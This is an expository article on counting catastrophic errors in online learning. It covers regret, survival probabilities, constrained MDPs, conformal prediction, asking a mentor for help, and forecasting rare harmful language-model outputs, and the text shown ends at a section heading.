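# Counting catastrophic errors in online learning: mistake bounds, abstention and asking for help

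## What does it mean to count catastrophic errors separately?

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory about learners that make decisions one after another and improve as they go. There is no separate training period, so every decision counts, including those made when the learner knows almost nothing. Theorists usually judge a learner by its total errors or total reward over the whole run, compared with what some good fixed rule would have got from the same inputs.

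Total reward is a sensible measure when later success can make up for early failure. A spam filter that misfiles ten messages in its first week has done no lasting damage, but a car that hits a pedestrian has done harm that no amount of good driving can undo. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls such irreparable errors catastrophes and observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the learner can recover from any error. Counting catastrophes separately means measuring how many the learner commits over its whole run (the *catastrophe count*), or how likely it is to commit even one, and keeping the result out of the reward total.

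### How an online learner plays

The learner plays for *T* rounds (*T* is the *horizon*), and each round has the same four steps.

1. *Input.* An input arrives and the learner sees it.
2. *Decision.* The learner answers or acts.
3. *Feedback.* The learner finds out something about whether the decision was right. In the standard model, which Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, set out formally, it sees the correct answer every time, whatever it decided.
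4. *Update.* The learner revises what it believes, and the next round begins.

In a small example, the doses of a drug run from 1 to 100 in whole units and arrive one at a time, in any order. A dose is safe if it is at most some threshold, a whole number between 0 and 100 that the learner does not know. (If the threshold is 0, no dose is safe.) The learner must call each dose "safe" or "unsafe". Calling a harmful dose safe may harm somebody irreversibly, while calling a safe dose unsafe deprives a patient of a benefit.

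The 101 possible thresholds form the *hypothesis class*, the set of candidate rules among which the learner tries to find the true one. Suppose dose 40 turns out safe and dose 70 turns out harmful. The threshold must then lie between 40 and 69. These 30 candidates form the *version space*, the set of hypotheses that agree with everything observed so far. They disagree only about the 29 doses from 41 to 69, so a sensible learner can make mistakes only on those doses.

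All this assumes that some threshold fits, which theorists call the *realizable* setting. In the *agnostic* setting, the true rule need not be in the class. For example, patients may differ, so that dose 60 harms one and helps the next, and every threshold is wrong some of the time. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the agnostic setting in another way. A true rule exists, but an adversary falsifies the answers on some rounds, and the learner doesn't know which rounds or how many.

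A bare count of errors is not a fair test when no rule fits, so theorists measure *regret*, which is the learner's errors minus those of the best rule in the class on the same inputs:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t \neq y_t] \;-\; \min_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f(x_t) \neq y_t]$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $\hat{y}_t$ is the learner's answer and $y_t$ is the correct answer, and each sum counts mistakes. If the best threshold errs 10 times in 1,000 rounds and the learner errs 35 times, the regret is 25. Regret is *sublinear* when regret divided by the horizon *T* goes to zero as *T* grows, and *subconstant* when regret itself goes to zero. In the realizable setting the best rule makes no errors, so regret is the number of mistakes the learner makes.

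The source of the inputs also matters a great deal. The easiest case is *i.i.d.* inputs, which are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In the hardest case, an adversary picks each input, possibly after watching everything the learner has done. *Smoothed* inputs lie in between. Each is drawn from a distribution that the adversary picks, but the distribution must not concentrate on a few points. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) expresses this condition with a number σ. The probability of any set of inputs may be at most 1/σ times its probability under the uniform distribution. For the hundred doses, σ = 1 forces the adversary to use the uniform distribution, σ = 1/10 caps each dose's probability at 10 percent, and σ = 1/100 lets the adversary pick the dose outright.

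How much the adversary's freedom hurts the learner depends on how flexible the hypothesis class is. The *VC dimension* (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label a single dose, such as 50, either way, but no threshold can label the lower of two doses harmful and the higher one safe, so their VC dimension is 1. As Blanchard and Kpotufe recall, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning from i.i.d. inputs, while fully adversarial inputs require a finite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst realizable case.

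Abstaining and asking for help also matter when some errors are very bad. A learner *abstains* when it declines to predict or act on a round, for a smaller penalty than an error. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models this as a choice between doing nothing, for a guaranteed reward of 0, and committing to an action whose reward is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. A *query* is a request for help from a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows what they would do with the current input. In the protocol of Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues for avoiding catastrophe, the learner sees the input and decides whether to ask. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action before choosing its own. If it doesn't, it never learns what the right action was on that round.

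### Why not just use a very large penalty?

The obvious alternative to a separate count is to leave catastrophes inside the reward and penalize them heavily. Suppose a learner gains 1 point for each patient whom a dose helps and loses 1,000 for each catastrophe. A learner that helps 1,001 patients and causes one catastrophe then scores 1 point, while a learner that withholds every dose and harms nobody scores 0. A learner that maximizes reward will therefore accept a catastrophe whenever that lets it help more than 1,000 additional patients.

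The same trade occurs with small risks. Suppose a dose earns 1 point with probability 1 − ε and causes a catastrophe with probability ε, while withholding it earns 0. If a catastrophe carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the expected gain from giving the dose is (1 − ε) − 1,000ε, which is positive whenever ε is below 1/1,001. A penalty of a million lowers the cutoff to about one in a million, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

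Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Their "Safety First" axiom describes someone who ranks any gamble with a chance, however small, of one infinitely bad outcome below every safe gamble. Suppose *p* and *q* are safe options and *p* is better. Any mixture of *p* with the bad outcome ranks below *q*, while *p* alone ranks above *q*, so no mixture is exactly as good as *q*. But the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory requires such a break-even mixture to exist, so no single number can express the preference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains the continuity axiom in the same terms. A pair of numbers can express the preference if one compares the chance of safety first and uses reward only to break ties. An awkward consequence is that the tiniest gain in safety outweighs any amount of reward, so the learner withholds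 the dose wherever that is even slightly safer.

Defenders of penalties have a fair reply, which is that the theorem ranges over every conceivable gamble and a particular environment does not offer them all. Say that gains are at most 1 per round over 1,000 rounds, and that any two available policies with different chances of catastrophe differ by at least 0.001. Then any penalty above 1,000,000 makes a safest policy come out on top. *ROSARL* (2023) derives the smallest penalty at which an optimal policy minimizes the probability of reaching unsafe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) has a related guarantee for a setting in which an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within *H* steps, and the learner then stays there forever and pays *C* on every round. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and each round of delay shrinks a reward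 by a factor γ, the unsafe action brings at most $r_{\max}$ for *H* rounds and −*C* ever after, while the safe one brings at least $r_{\min}$ throughout. The safe action wins whenever

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

So a finite penalty can be enough. But the right size depends on facts about the environment that a learner starting from nothing does not have, such as the smallest gap between two risks or the number of steps to disaster. The second guarantee also covers only actions that are certain to lead to harm. When an action has a small chance of harm, a finite penalty again sets an exchange rate between reward and the risk of harm.

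Penalties have had mixed results at best in experiments. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) reports tests with a penalty of 1 in one simulated task and 1,000 in another, on the scale of each task's ordinary reward, and lists the difficulty of choosing the number as one drawback. A separate safety layer, which corrects the learner's actions before they take effect, kept violations at zero where the penalty failed. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse* (2016) describes another failure in deep Q-networks, which learn from a store of recent experience. Once the catastrophic episodes drop out of the store, the network stops discouraging the behavior that led to them, and the learner may repeat it. Even a network with a perfect memory has to go through the catastrophe once before it can learn from the penalty.

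### Reward, count, and a clean record

When we count catastrophes separately from reward, we must still choose whether to measure how many occur or the chance that none occurs. Suppose there are 10,000 patients, each patient helped earns 1 point, the penalty for a catastrophe is 1,000 points as before, and treatment continues after a catastrophe.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected catastrophes | Chance of none |
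|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold every dose | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Treat everyone, and harm exactly one patient | 8,999 | 1 | 0% |
| Treat everyone, with a 1% chance of a flaw that harms 100 patients | 8,999 | 1 | 99% |

Treating everyone has the same expected reward and the same expected number of catastrophes in both cases, but the policy that is sure to harm one patient can never avoid catastrophe, while the one with a rare shared flaw probably will. Which measure matters depends on the harm. If each catastrophe is one patient's death, the deaths add up, so it is natural to limit their number. If a single catastrophe would end everything, the count cannot exceed one, so only the chance of avoiding it matters. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues study both the total amount of irreversible damage and the probability of getting through the run without a catastrophe.

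### Heaven or Hell

Whichever target one picks, a learner cannot be sure of reaching it without some assumption about its world. Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) gives an example in which a learner has two actions and cannot tell which of two possible worlds it is in before it acts. In one world, starting with action 0 earns a reward of 1 on every round, and starting with action 1 earns 0 on every round. In the other world, the actions are swapped. Nothing the learner does after its first action changes its rewards.

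Someone who knew which world they were in would collect *m* over *m* rounds. A learner that starts with action 0 collects *m* in one world and nothing in the other, and starting with action 1 swaps these outcomes. Tossing a coin does not help much, because the learner then has a one-half chance of permanent ruin in either world. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

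Some researchers have avoided the problem by changing the scoring. If regret compares the learner with an ideal policy that starts from the learner's current position, a learner in Hell scores perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. This scoring ignores the error that put the learner there, so few people would accept it as a way to judge a surgeon.

Methods for avoiding catastrophic errors depend on assumptions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues sort the existing literature by whether it assumes that every error is recoverable (or that somebody periodically resets the learner), that the learner has enough prior knowledge to stay safe, or that it can get outside help. Abstention also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable for an optional drug but false for an aircraft in flight.

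The dose example assumes that safety has a threshold, so if a dose of 40 is safe, every smaller dose is safe too. Without this assumption, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ ways to sort the doses into safe and harmful, and knowing about one dose would be no guide to any other. Even with the threshold, a learner that can find the threshold only by giving doses has no dose it can be certain is safe to try, because the threshold might be 0.

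### Christiano's "Learning with catastrophes"

Paul Christiano gave an early statement of the zero-tolerance view in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. *Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that we are unwilling to let happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. The test is whether the event is acceptable, not whether it is reparable, though the two will usually go together. Christiano describes an algorithm by two numbers that he does not combine: the probability that it fails, meaning that it causes even one catastrophe in real operation, and the total reward it earns if it does not.

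Christiano avoids the Heaven or Hell problem by assuming that some policy is never catastrophic, no matter what nature does, and that an oracle can recognize a catastrophe from a transcript of what the learner observed and did. For weak systems, the oracle might be a human reviewer. For powerful ones, it would have to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the learner. The learner cannot consult the oracle during real action, but the oracle will judge invented transcripts, so training can start before the learner has done anything.

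That gives a procedure. Before each real episode, we run the learner in every possible environment. Whenever the oracle finds a catastrophe, we add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start over. Christiano argues that if the learner is competent, the process converges, and the number of repeats is at most the time the learner needs to learn an optimal catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. This procedure again uses a small penalty, but that is less objectionable here because the catastrophes that teach the learner never actually happen. Searching every possible environment takes exponential time, so Christiano suggests replacing the search with a second learner trained to find the first one's failures. He adds that this approach has serious problems and that he does not think it can work on its own.

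A commenter on the post questioned the assumption that a never-catastrophic policy exists. If nature can do anything computable and the oracle looks only at outcomes, then for any outcome the oracle labels catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the learner does, so no policy is safe. A safe policy can exist only if nature has limits or the oracle judges the learner's decisions. Christiano's definition leans toward judging decisions, since he would mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations we have a right to expect it to handle. Another post on the problem, *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, makes an assumption about the learner instead. It shows that a learner facing adversarial examples can achieve sublinear regret with a sublinear number of exploration steps if its beliefs about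 the risk of catastrophe contain a grain of truth.

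## Why can a low catastrophe rate still allow unlimited catastrophes?

The *catastrophe rate* is the number of catastrophes divided by the number of rounds, or the chance of a catastrophe per round. It can fall toward zero while the number of catastrophes grows without limit, as long as the number of rounds grows faster. Suppose a learner causes √*T* catastrophes in *T* rounds. In 10,000 rounds it causes 100, a rate of 1 percent. In a million rounds it causes 1,000, a rate of 0.1 percent.

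The expected number of catastrophes is the sum of the chances of one in each round, so it depends heavily on how fast the risk falls.

| Chance of a catastrophe in round *t* | Expected count, million rounds | Expected count, billion rounds | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(2√*t*) | about 1,000 | about 31,600 | 0 |
| 1/*t* | about 14 | about 21 | 0 |
| 1/*t*² | less than 1.65 | less than 1.65 | 0 |
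| Always one in a million | 1 | 1,000 | one in a million |

The first row is the √*T* learner again. In the second row, the sum grows like the natural logarithm of *T*. It has no upper limit, but a thousand times as many rounds adds only about 7 catastrophes. In the third row, the sum converges to π²/6, or about 1.645.

The constant risk in the last row is the only one whose rate does not vanish, but it produces fewer expected catastrophes than the 1/*t* risk for about the first 17 million rounds, and fewer than the √*T* learner for the first trillion. So a vanishing rate doesn't guarantee fewer catastrophes than a constant one over a run of realistic length.

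### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

An expected count is an average over many possible runs. The two Borel–Cantelli lemmas describe what happens within a single endless run. Below, $P(E_t)$ denotes the chance of a catastrophe in round *t*.

- *First lemma.* If $\sum_t P(E_t)$ is finite, then with probability 1 only finitely many catastrophes occur. The rounds may depend on one another in any way.
- *Second lemma.* If $\sum_t P(E_t)$ is infinite and the rounds are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many catastrophes occur.

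The first lemma has a short proof. The chance of at least one catastrophe after round *n* is at most the sum of the chances from round *n* + 1 onward. If the sum over all rounds is finite, this remaining sum shrinks to zero as *n* grows. With chances of 1/*t*², for example, the chance of any catastrophe after round 1,000 is at most about 0.001.

A guarantee of "finitely many" catastrophes is weak because it gives no specific bound on their number and doesn't rule out an early one. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe in round *t* is exactly 1/*t*², one is certain in round 1. Keeping the sum of the chances over all rounds at or below 0.01 is enough to be at least 99 percent sure of having none.

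The second lemma fails without independence. Suppose a machine leaves the factory with a hidden defect of size *U*, a random number between 0 and 1, and causes a catastrophe in round *t* exactly when *U* is less than 1/*t*. The chance of a catastrophe in round *t* is 1/*t*, and the sum of these chances is infinite. But any machine with a positive *U* eventually stops causing catastrophes. A machine with *U* = 0.01, for example, causes them only in rounds 1 to 99.

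This matters because a learner changes after its errors, so its rounds are seldom independent. Paul Lévy's extension of the lemmas covers such cases by using the chance of a catastrophe in each round given everything that happened before it. With probability 1, infinitely many catastrophes occur exactly when these conditional chances have an infinite sum. The machine fits this version too, because once it gets through one round safely, its conditional chance of a catastrophe is zero from then on.

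### When can a learner survive forever?

For a harm that ends everything, we need the chance that no catastrophe ever occurs. Let $p_t$ be the chance of a catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has occurred earlier. As Plaut and colleagues note, the chain rule of probability then gives the chance of surviving all *T* rounds as a product, with no need for the rounds to be independent:

$$P(\text{no catastrophe in } T \text{ rounds}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - p_t).$$

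When every $p_t$ is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is positive exactly when the sum of the $p_t$ is finite. Since $1 - p \le e^{-p}$, the chance of surviving $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-(p_1 + \cdots + p_T)}$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the $p_t$ after some round $n$ add up to less than one half, so a learner that survives through round $n$ has a better than even chance of surviving forever. The chance of surviving through round $n$ is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers.

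If $p_t$ = 1/(*t* + 1), the product equals 1/(*T* + 1), so the learner has about one chance in a million of surviving a million rounds. If $p_t$ = 1/(*t* + 1)², the product never falls below one half. A constant risk of one in a million leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a million rounds and practically no chance of surviving a billion.

### Guarantees that limit only an average

Sublinear regret, the standard goal in online learning, only requires the average regret per round to approach zero. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) points out that, for learners that play repeated episodes, regret does not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones, and a learner with optimal regret may still make infinitely many mistakes. For example, a learner could give the worst possible treatment to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best possible treatment to everyone else. It would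 harm infinitely many patients, but only about √*T* of the first *T*, so its regret would be sublinear.

That paper's alternative starts from PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, which limit the number of episodes in which the learner falls short of the best policy by more than a chosen amount ε. A *uniform-PAC* bound does this for every ε at once. It also implies small regret, but small regret does not imply a limited number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues seek subconstant regret for a similar reason. They want the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero, not just the average chance per round.

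#### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process is a common model of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) with safety limits. As the learner moves through a series of states, its actions earn rewards but also incur a separate cost, such as collisions. A policy is acceptable if its *expected* cost per episode stays within a threshold. If the threshold is 0.01 collisions per episode, an acceptable policy may still cause 10,000 collisions in a million episodes.

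A learner that does not know its environment will also break the constraint while it learns. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways to add up the violations over *K* episodes. If $v_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode *k* minus the threshold, the two sums are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0, v_k).$$

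In the first sum, a very cautious episode cancels a dangerous one. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 0.2 and 0. After 1,000 episodes, the first sum is 0 and the second is 50. Efroni and colleagues prove limits that grow as √*K* for several algorithms. For those based on linear programming, the limit applies to the second sum. For the computationally lighter ones, which resemble methods used in practice, they could prove it only for the first sum.

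The lighter algorithms penalize unsafe behavior, raising the penalty after a violation and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) explain in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the resulting policies can oscillate around the best safe policy forever, with only their average converging. In their simulations of a small random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the standard algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. A higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but no smaller.

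Müller and colleagues add a regularization term that damps the oscillations, and prove that the second sum grows no faster than $K^{0.93}$. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 380,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √*K*. Their simulations did better than the theorem suggests. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) examines whether an efficient algorithm of this family can reach √*K*.

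Even √*K* does not make the number of bad episodes finite. If the second sum is at most √*K*, then at most √*K*/ε episodes can exceed the threshold by ε or more. With ε = 0.01, that allows 100,000 such episodes in a million and about 3.2 million in a billion. Müller and colleagues are open about this. They promise safety only in most episodes, because a learner cannot explore an unknown environment of this kind without violations unless one assumes something more. (Methods with zero violations do assume more, such as an initial policy that the learner knows to be safe.)

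#### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the learner returns a set of answers that should contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α. The learner measures how far its past forecasts were from the truth and finds the distance that covers a fraction 1 − α of those cases. The set contains every answer within that distance of the new forecast. The usual guarantee requires the past and future cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution.

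Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without this requirement. Their learner uses a working level $\alpha_t$ in place of α and adjusts it after each round:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers the level and makes the next set wider, while a success raises it and makes the next set narrower. Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data, the fraction of misses over *T* rounds satisfies

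$$\left| \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t - \alpha \right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1 - \alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

In their experiment on stock market volatility, α and $\alpha_1$ are 0.1 and γ is 0.005. The number of misses must then stay within 181 of *T*/10, so a million rounds produce about 100,000 misses. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

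The bound also limits how far the miss rate can fall below its target. With these settings, each success raises the level by 0.0005. After about 1,800 rounds without a miss, the level passes 1, the next set is empty, and a miss is certain. This is reasonable for market forecasts, because sets that never miss are probably too wide to be useful. It makes less sense when misses are catastrophes, since a surgical robot should not take more risks because it has gone a long time without an accident.

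Setting the target α to zero would make the number of misses finite. The level starts at $\alpha_1$ = 0.1, each miss lowers it by 0.005, and nothing raises it, so it is below zero after at most 21 misses. From then on, the set contains every possible answer, so it never misses but conveys no information.

#### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In its system, KnowNo, a language model proposes several next steps and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If one step remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a human to choose. The system calibrates itself on 400 labeled examples. With 99 percent confidence over the choice of these examples, the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks from the same distribution, provided that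 the human helps faithfully and the robot can carry out the chosen steps.

Ren and colleagues set ε to 0.25 in a test where a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps. The robot asked for help in 92 percent of trials and succeeded in 74 percent, compared with 38 percent without help. In a kitchen test with ε = 0.15, the robot chose a correct plan 87 percent of the time but completed only 76 percent of the tasks, because a correct plan can still fail in execution.

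At ε = 0.15, a robot that performs ten tasks a day may fail about 550 times a year. Most of these failures would be harmless, like putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl. But the kitchen test also included an instruction to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one, and under the guarantee, microwaving the metal bowl counts the same as misplacing a block.

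A smaller ε requires a larger calibration set. With *N* examples, the basic method can support an ε below 1/(*N* + 1) only by keeping every option, which makes the robot ask for help every time. So 400 examples allow an ε of about 0.25 percent at best, and an ε of one in 100,000 requires roughly 100,000 examples. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, so at that rate 100,000 would take about 375 hours.

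### What testing can show

Testing has a similar problem with scale. Suppose we run *N* independent trials, each with probability *p* of failure, and see no failures. The probability of this result is $(1-p)^N$, which drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*N*. That value is therefore the 95 percent upper confidence limit on *p*.

A million clean trials therefore leave open a failure chance of three in a million, which would mean 3,000 expected catastrophes in a billion rounds. To bring that figure down to one, we would need three billion clean trials, three times the number of rounds in the deployment.

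For each test query, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a language model will give a harmful answer, called the query's *elicitation probability*. This provides more information than recording only whether the model gave a harmful answer. A query that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly look safe if tried once, but its elicitation probability shows that the model is not completely safe.

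The method then forecasts how the highest elicitation probability will grow with the number of queries. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, using a result from extreme value theory about the tails of distributions. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches. The line implies that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks as a power of *n*.

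For example, suppose *Q*(100) is 0.001 and *Q*(1,000) is 0.01. Then −log *Q* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, *Q* will be about 0.05 at 10,000 queries and 0.13 at 100,000. A developer who tested only 1,000 queries could therefore expect much worse queries after release.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers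 false confidence.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces a harmful answer, which is one minus a survival product like the one above. This chance can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is more than 99 percent.

In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers adapt to the model. Their experiments cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set. They expect the forecasts to extend to millions or billions of queries, but did not check this because it would be too expensive.

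### When is a rate enough?

If harms can be repaired, limiting their rate may be enough. A delivery firm that earns $1 per parcel and pays $50 for each one it breaks makes a profit as long as it breaks fewer than one in 50, however many it breaks in total.

A low rate can also be adequate when harm is irreparable, provided the deployment is short. A constant risk of one in a million per round adds up to a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over 10,000 rounds. A risk of 1/(*t* + 1)² in round *t* has a finite sum, but it gives an almost 50 percent chance of catastrophe over the same period, and half of that comes from the first round. The constant risk is therefore better for a deployment that will stop after 10,000 rounds. No real deployment lasts forever, so a defender of rates can reply that we should choose a rate low enough for the intended horizon.

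I think this reply is correct, but it only works if somebody knows the horizon and sticks to it. The horizon must also count the rounds played by every copy of the system. If 100,000 machines each run for 10,000 rounds, they play a billion rounds in total, and a risk of one in a million per round means 1,000 expected catastrophes. Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur thousands of times daily. They suggest monitoring elicitation probabilities during deployment to forecast how much longer deployment can continue at low risk, which would give the operator a chance to stop in time.

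## What follows from maximizing the chance of never suffering a catastrophe?

If a single catastrophe would end everything, a natural goal is to maximize the chance of never having one. Plaut and colleagues turn this goal into a learning problem by defining the payoff $\mu_t$ as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*, given that none has occurred so far. The learner tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, rather than their sum as in standard online learning, where a payoff measures how good a decision was.

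This product is the chance of surviving the whole run, by the chain rule. Let $A_t$ be the event that round *t* passes without a catastrophe. The chance of getting through two rounds is $P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)$, by the definition of conditional probability. A third round multiplies this by $P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)$, and so on.

The rounds need not be independent, because each factor takes the earlier rounds into account. Suppose half of all batches of a drug contain a contaminant, and a dose from such a batch harms the patient with probability 0.2. A single dose is safe with probability 0.9, and two doses from the same batch are both safe with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8² = 0.82. This is higher than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because a safe first dose is evidence of a clean batch, which raises the chance that the second dose is safe to about 0.911. The chain rule uses this updated chance, and 0.9 × 0.911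 ≈ 0.82.

The learner never observes these payoffs. After a safe round, it cannot tell whether the risk was one in a million or one in two. Plaut and colleagues accept that a learner may sometimes notice a close call, but they think it is unrealistic to assume the learner could observe the exact probability.

### Regret as a difference and as a ratio

To judge the learner, we compare it with a reference policy, usually the mentor's, on the same inputs. Let $m_t$ be the mentor's payoff in round *t* and $a_t$ the learner's. The simplest measure of regret is the difference between their chances of survival:

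$$R^{\text{diff}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \prod_{t=1}^{T} a_t.$$

An earlier draft by Plaut and colleagues used this definition. The version they published at the ICML conference in 2025 takes logarithms first, as do their conference slides:

$$R^{\log} = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} a_t.$$

The logarithmic version measures a ratio, since the learner's chance of survival is the mentor's multiplied by $e^{-R^{\log}}$. The two versions nearly agree when both chances are high. If the mentor survives with probability 0.99 and the learner with 0.98, both regrets are about 0.01. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001, the difference between them is still about 0.01, but the logarithmic regret is 4.6, because the learner is a hundred times less likely to survive than the mentor.

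Plaut and colleagues call the logarithmic version stricter. If it goes to zero, so does the difference between the mentor's and the learner's chances of survival. The converse is false, because when the mentor's own chance of survival goes to zero, the difference does too, even if the learner is reckless.

The drawback of this strictness is that a single payoff of zero makes the logarithmic regret infinite. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's payoffs never fall below some positive number, and they assign infinite regret to a learner that takes a certainly fatal action. A learner that copies a perfect mentor except for a one-in-a-million chance of taking such an action has infinite expected logarithmic regret, even though it survives with probability 0.999999.

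### From sums to products

Most results in online learning concern sums, so it helps to know when a small *additive* regret, $\sum_t m_t - \sum_t a_t$, implies a small difference between the products. For any payoffs between 0 and 1,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \prod_{t=1}^{T} a_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\, m_t - a_t).$$

To prove this, start with the product of the mentor's payoffs and replace them with the learner's one at a time. Replacing the payoff for round *k* lowers the product by

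$$a_1 \cdots a_{k-1}\,(m_k - a_k)\,m_{k+1} \cdots m_T.$$

The factors outside the brackets are all between 0 and 1, so the product drops by at most max(0, $m_k - a_k$). Adding up the *T* drops gives the inequality.

If the mentor is at least as safe as the learner in every round, the right-hand side is exactly the additive regret, so subconstant additive regret implies that the difference between the products is also subconstant. Without this condition, the additive regret can be zero even when the learner's product is lower than the mentor's. For example, if the mentor's payoffs in two rounds are 0.9 and 0.9 and the learner's are 1 and 0.8, the sums are equal, but the products are 0.81 and 0.80. In their earlier draft, Plaut and colleagues cap the learner's payoff in each round at the mentor's, which prevents a safe round from canceling a dangerous one.

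The published version relates additive regret to logarithmic regret. When the mentor is at least as safe in every round and the learner's payoffs are positive,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (m_t - a_t) \;\le\; R^{\log} \;\le\; \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} (m_t - a_t)}{\min_t a_t}.$$

Both halves follow from applying the inequalities 1 − 1/*x* ≤ log *x* ≤ *x* − 1 to each ratio $m_t/a_t$. The published lemma omits the condition on the mentor from the second half, but the two-round example shows that it is needed, since the additive regret there is 0 and the logarithmic regret is about 0.012. With that condition, the two regrets differ by at most about 11 percent if the learner's payoffs never fall below 0.9.

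Suppose the mentor has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round. Over 1,000 rounds, it avoids catastrophe with probability 99.0 percent. The learners below add different amounts of risk.

| Learner's extra risk | Additive regret | Learner's chance of survival | Difference in survival | Logarithmic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 in each of 100 rounds | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
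| 0.5 in one round | 0.5 | 49.5% | 0.495 | 0.693 |
| 0.001 in every round | 1 | 36.4% | 0.626 | 1.001 |
| 0.01 in every round | 10 | 0.004% | 0.990 | 10.05 |

When the total extra risk is small, all three regrets are nearly equal. As it grows, the difference levels off below 1 while the other two keep rising. An upper bound of 1 or more on the additive regret therefore puts no useful limit on the difference, and the typical bound in online learning is around √*T*, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds.

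That is why Plaut and colleagues aim for subconstant regret. They explain that total regret falls as the learner prepares for a longer horizon, *T*. It cannot fall during a run, because regret against a safer mentor is a sum of nonnegative terms. Suppose the additive regret is 1/√*T*. A learner preparing for 1,000 rounds may add a total risk of 0.032, or about 32 in a million per round. One preparing for a million rounds may add only 0.001 in total, or one in a billion per round, so it must be more careful from the start.

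### Why the geometric mean is too forgiving

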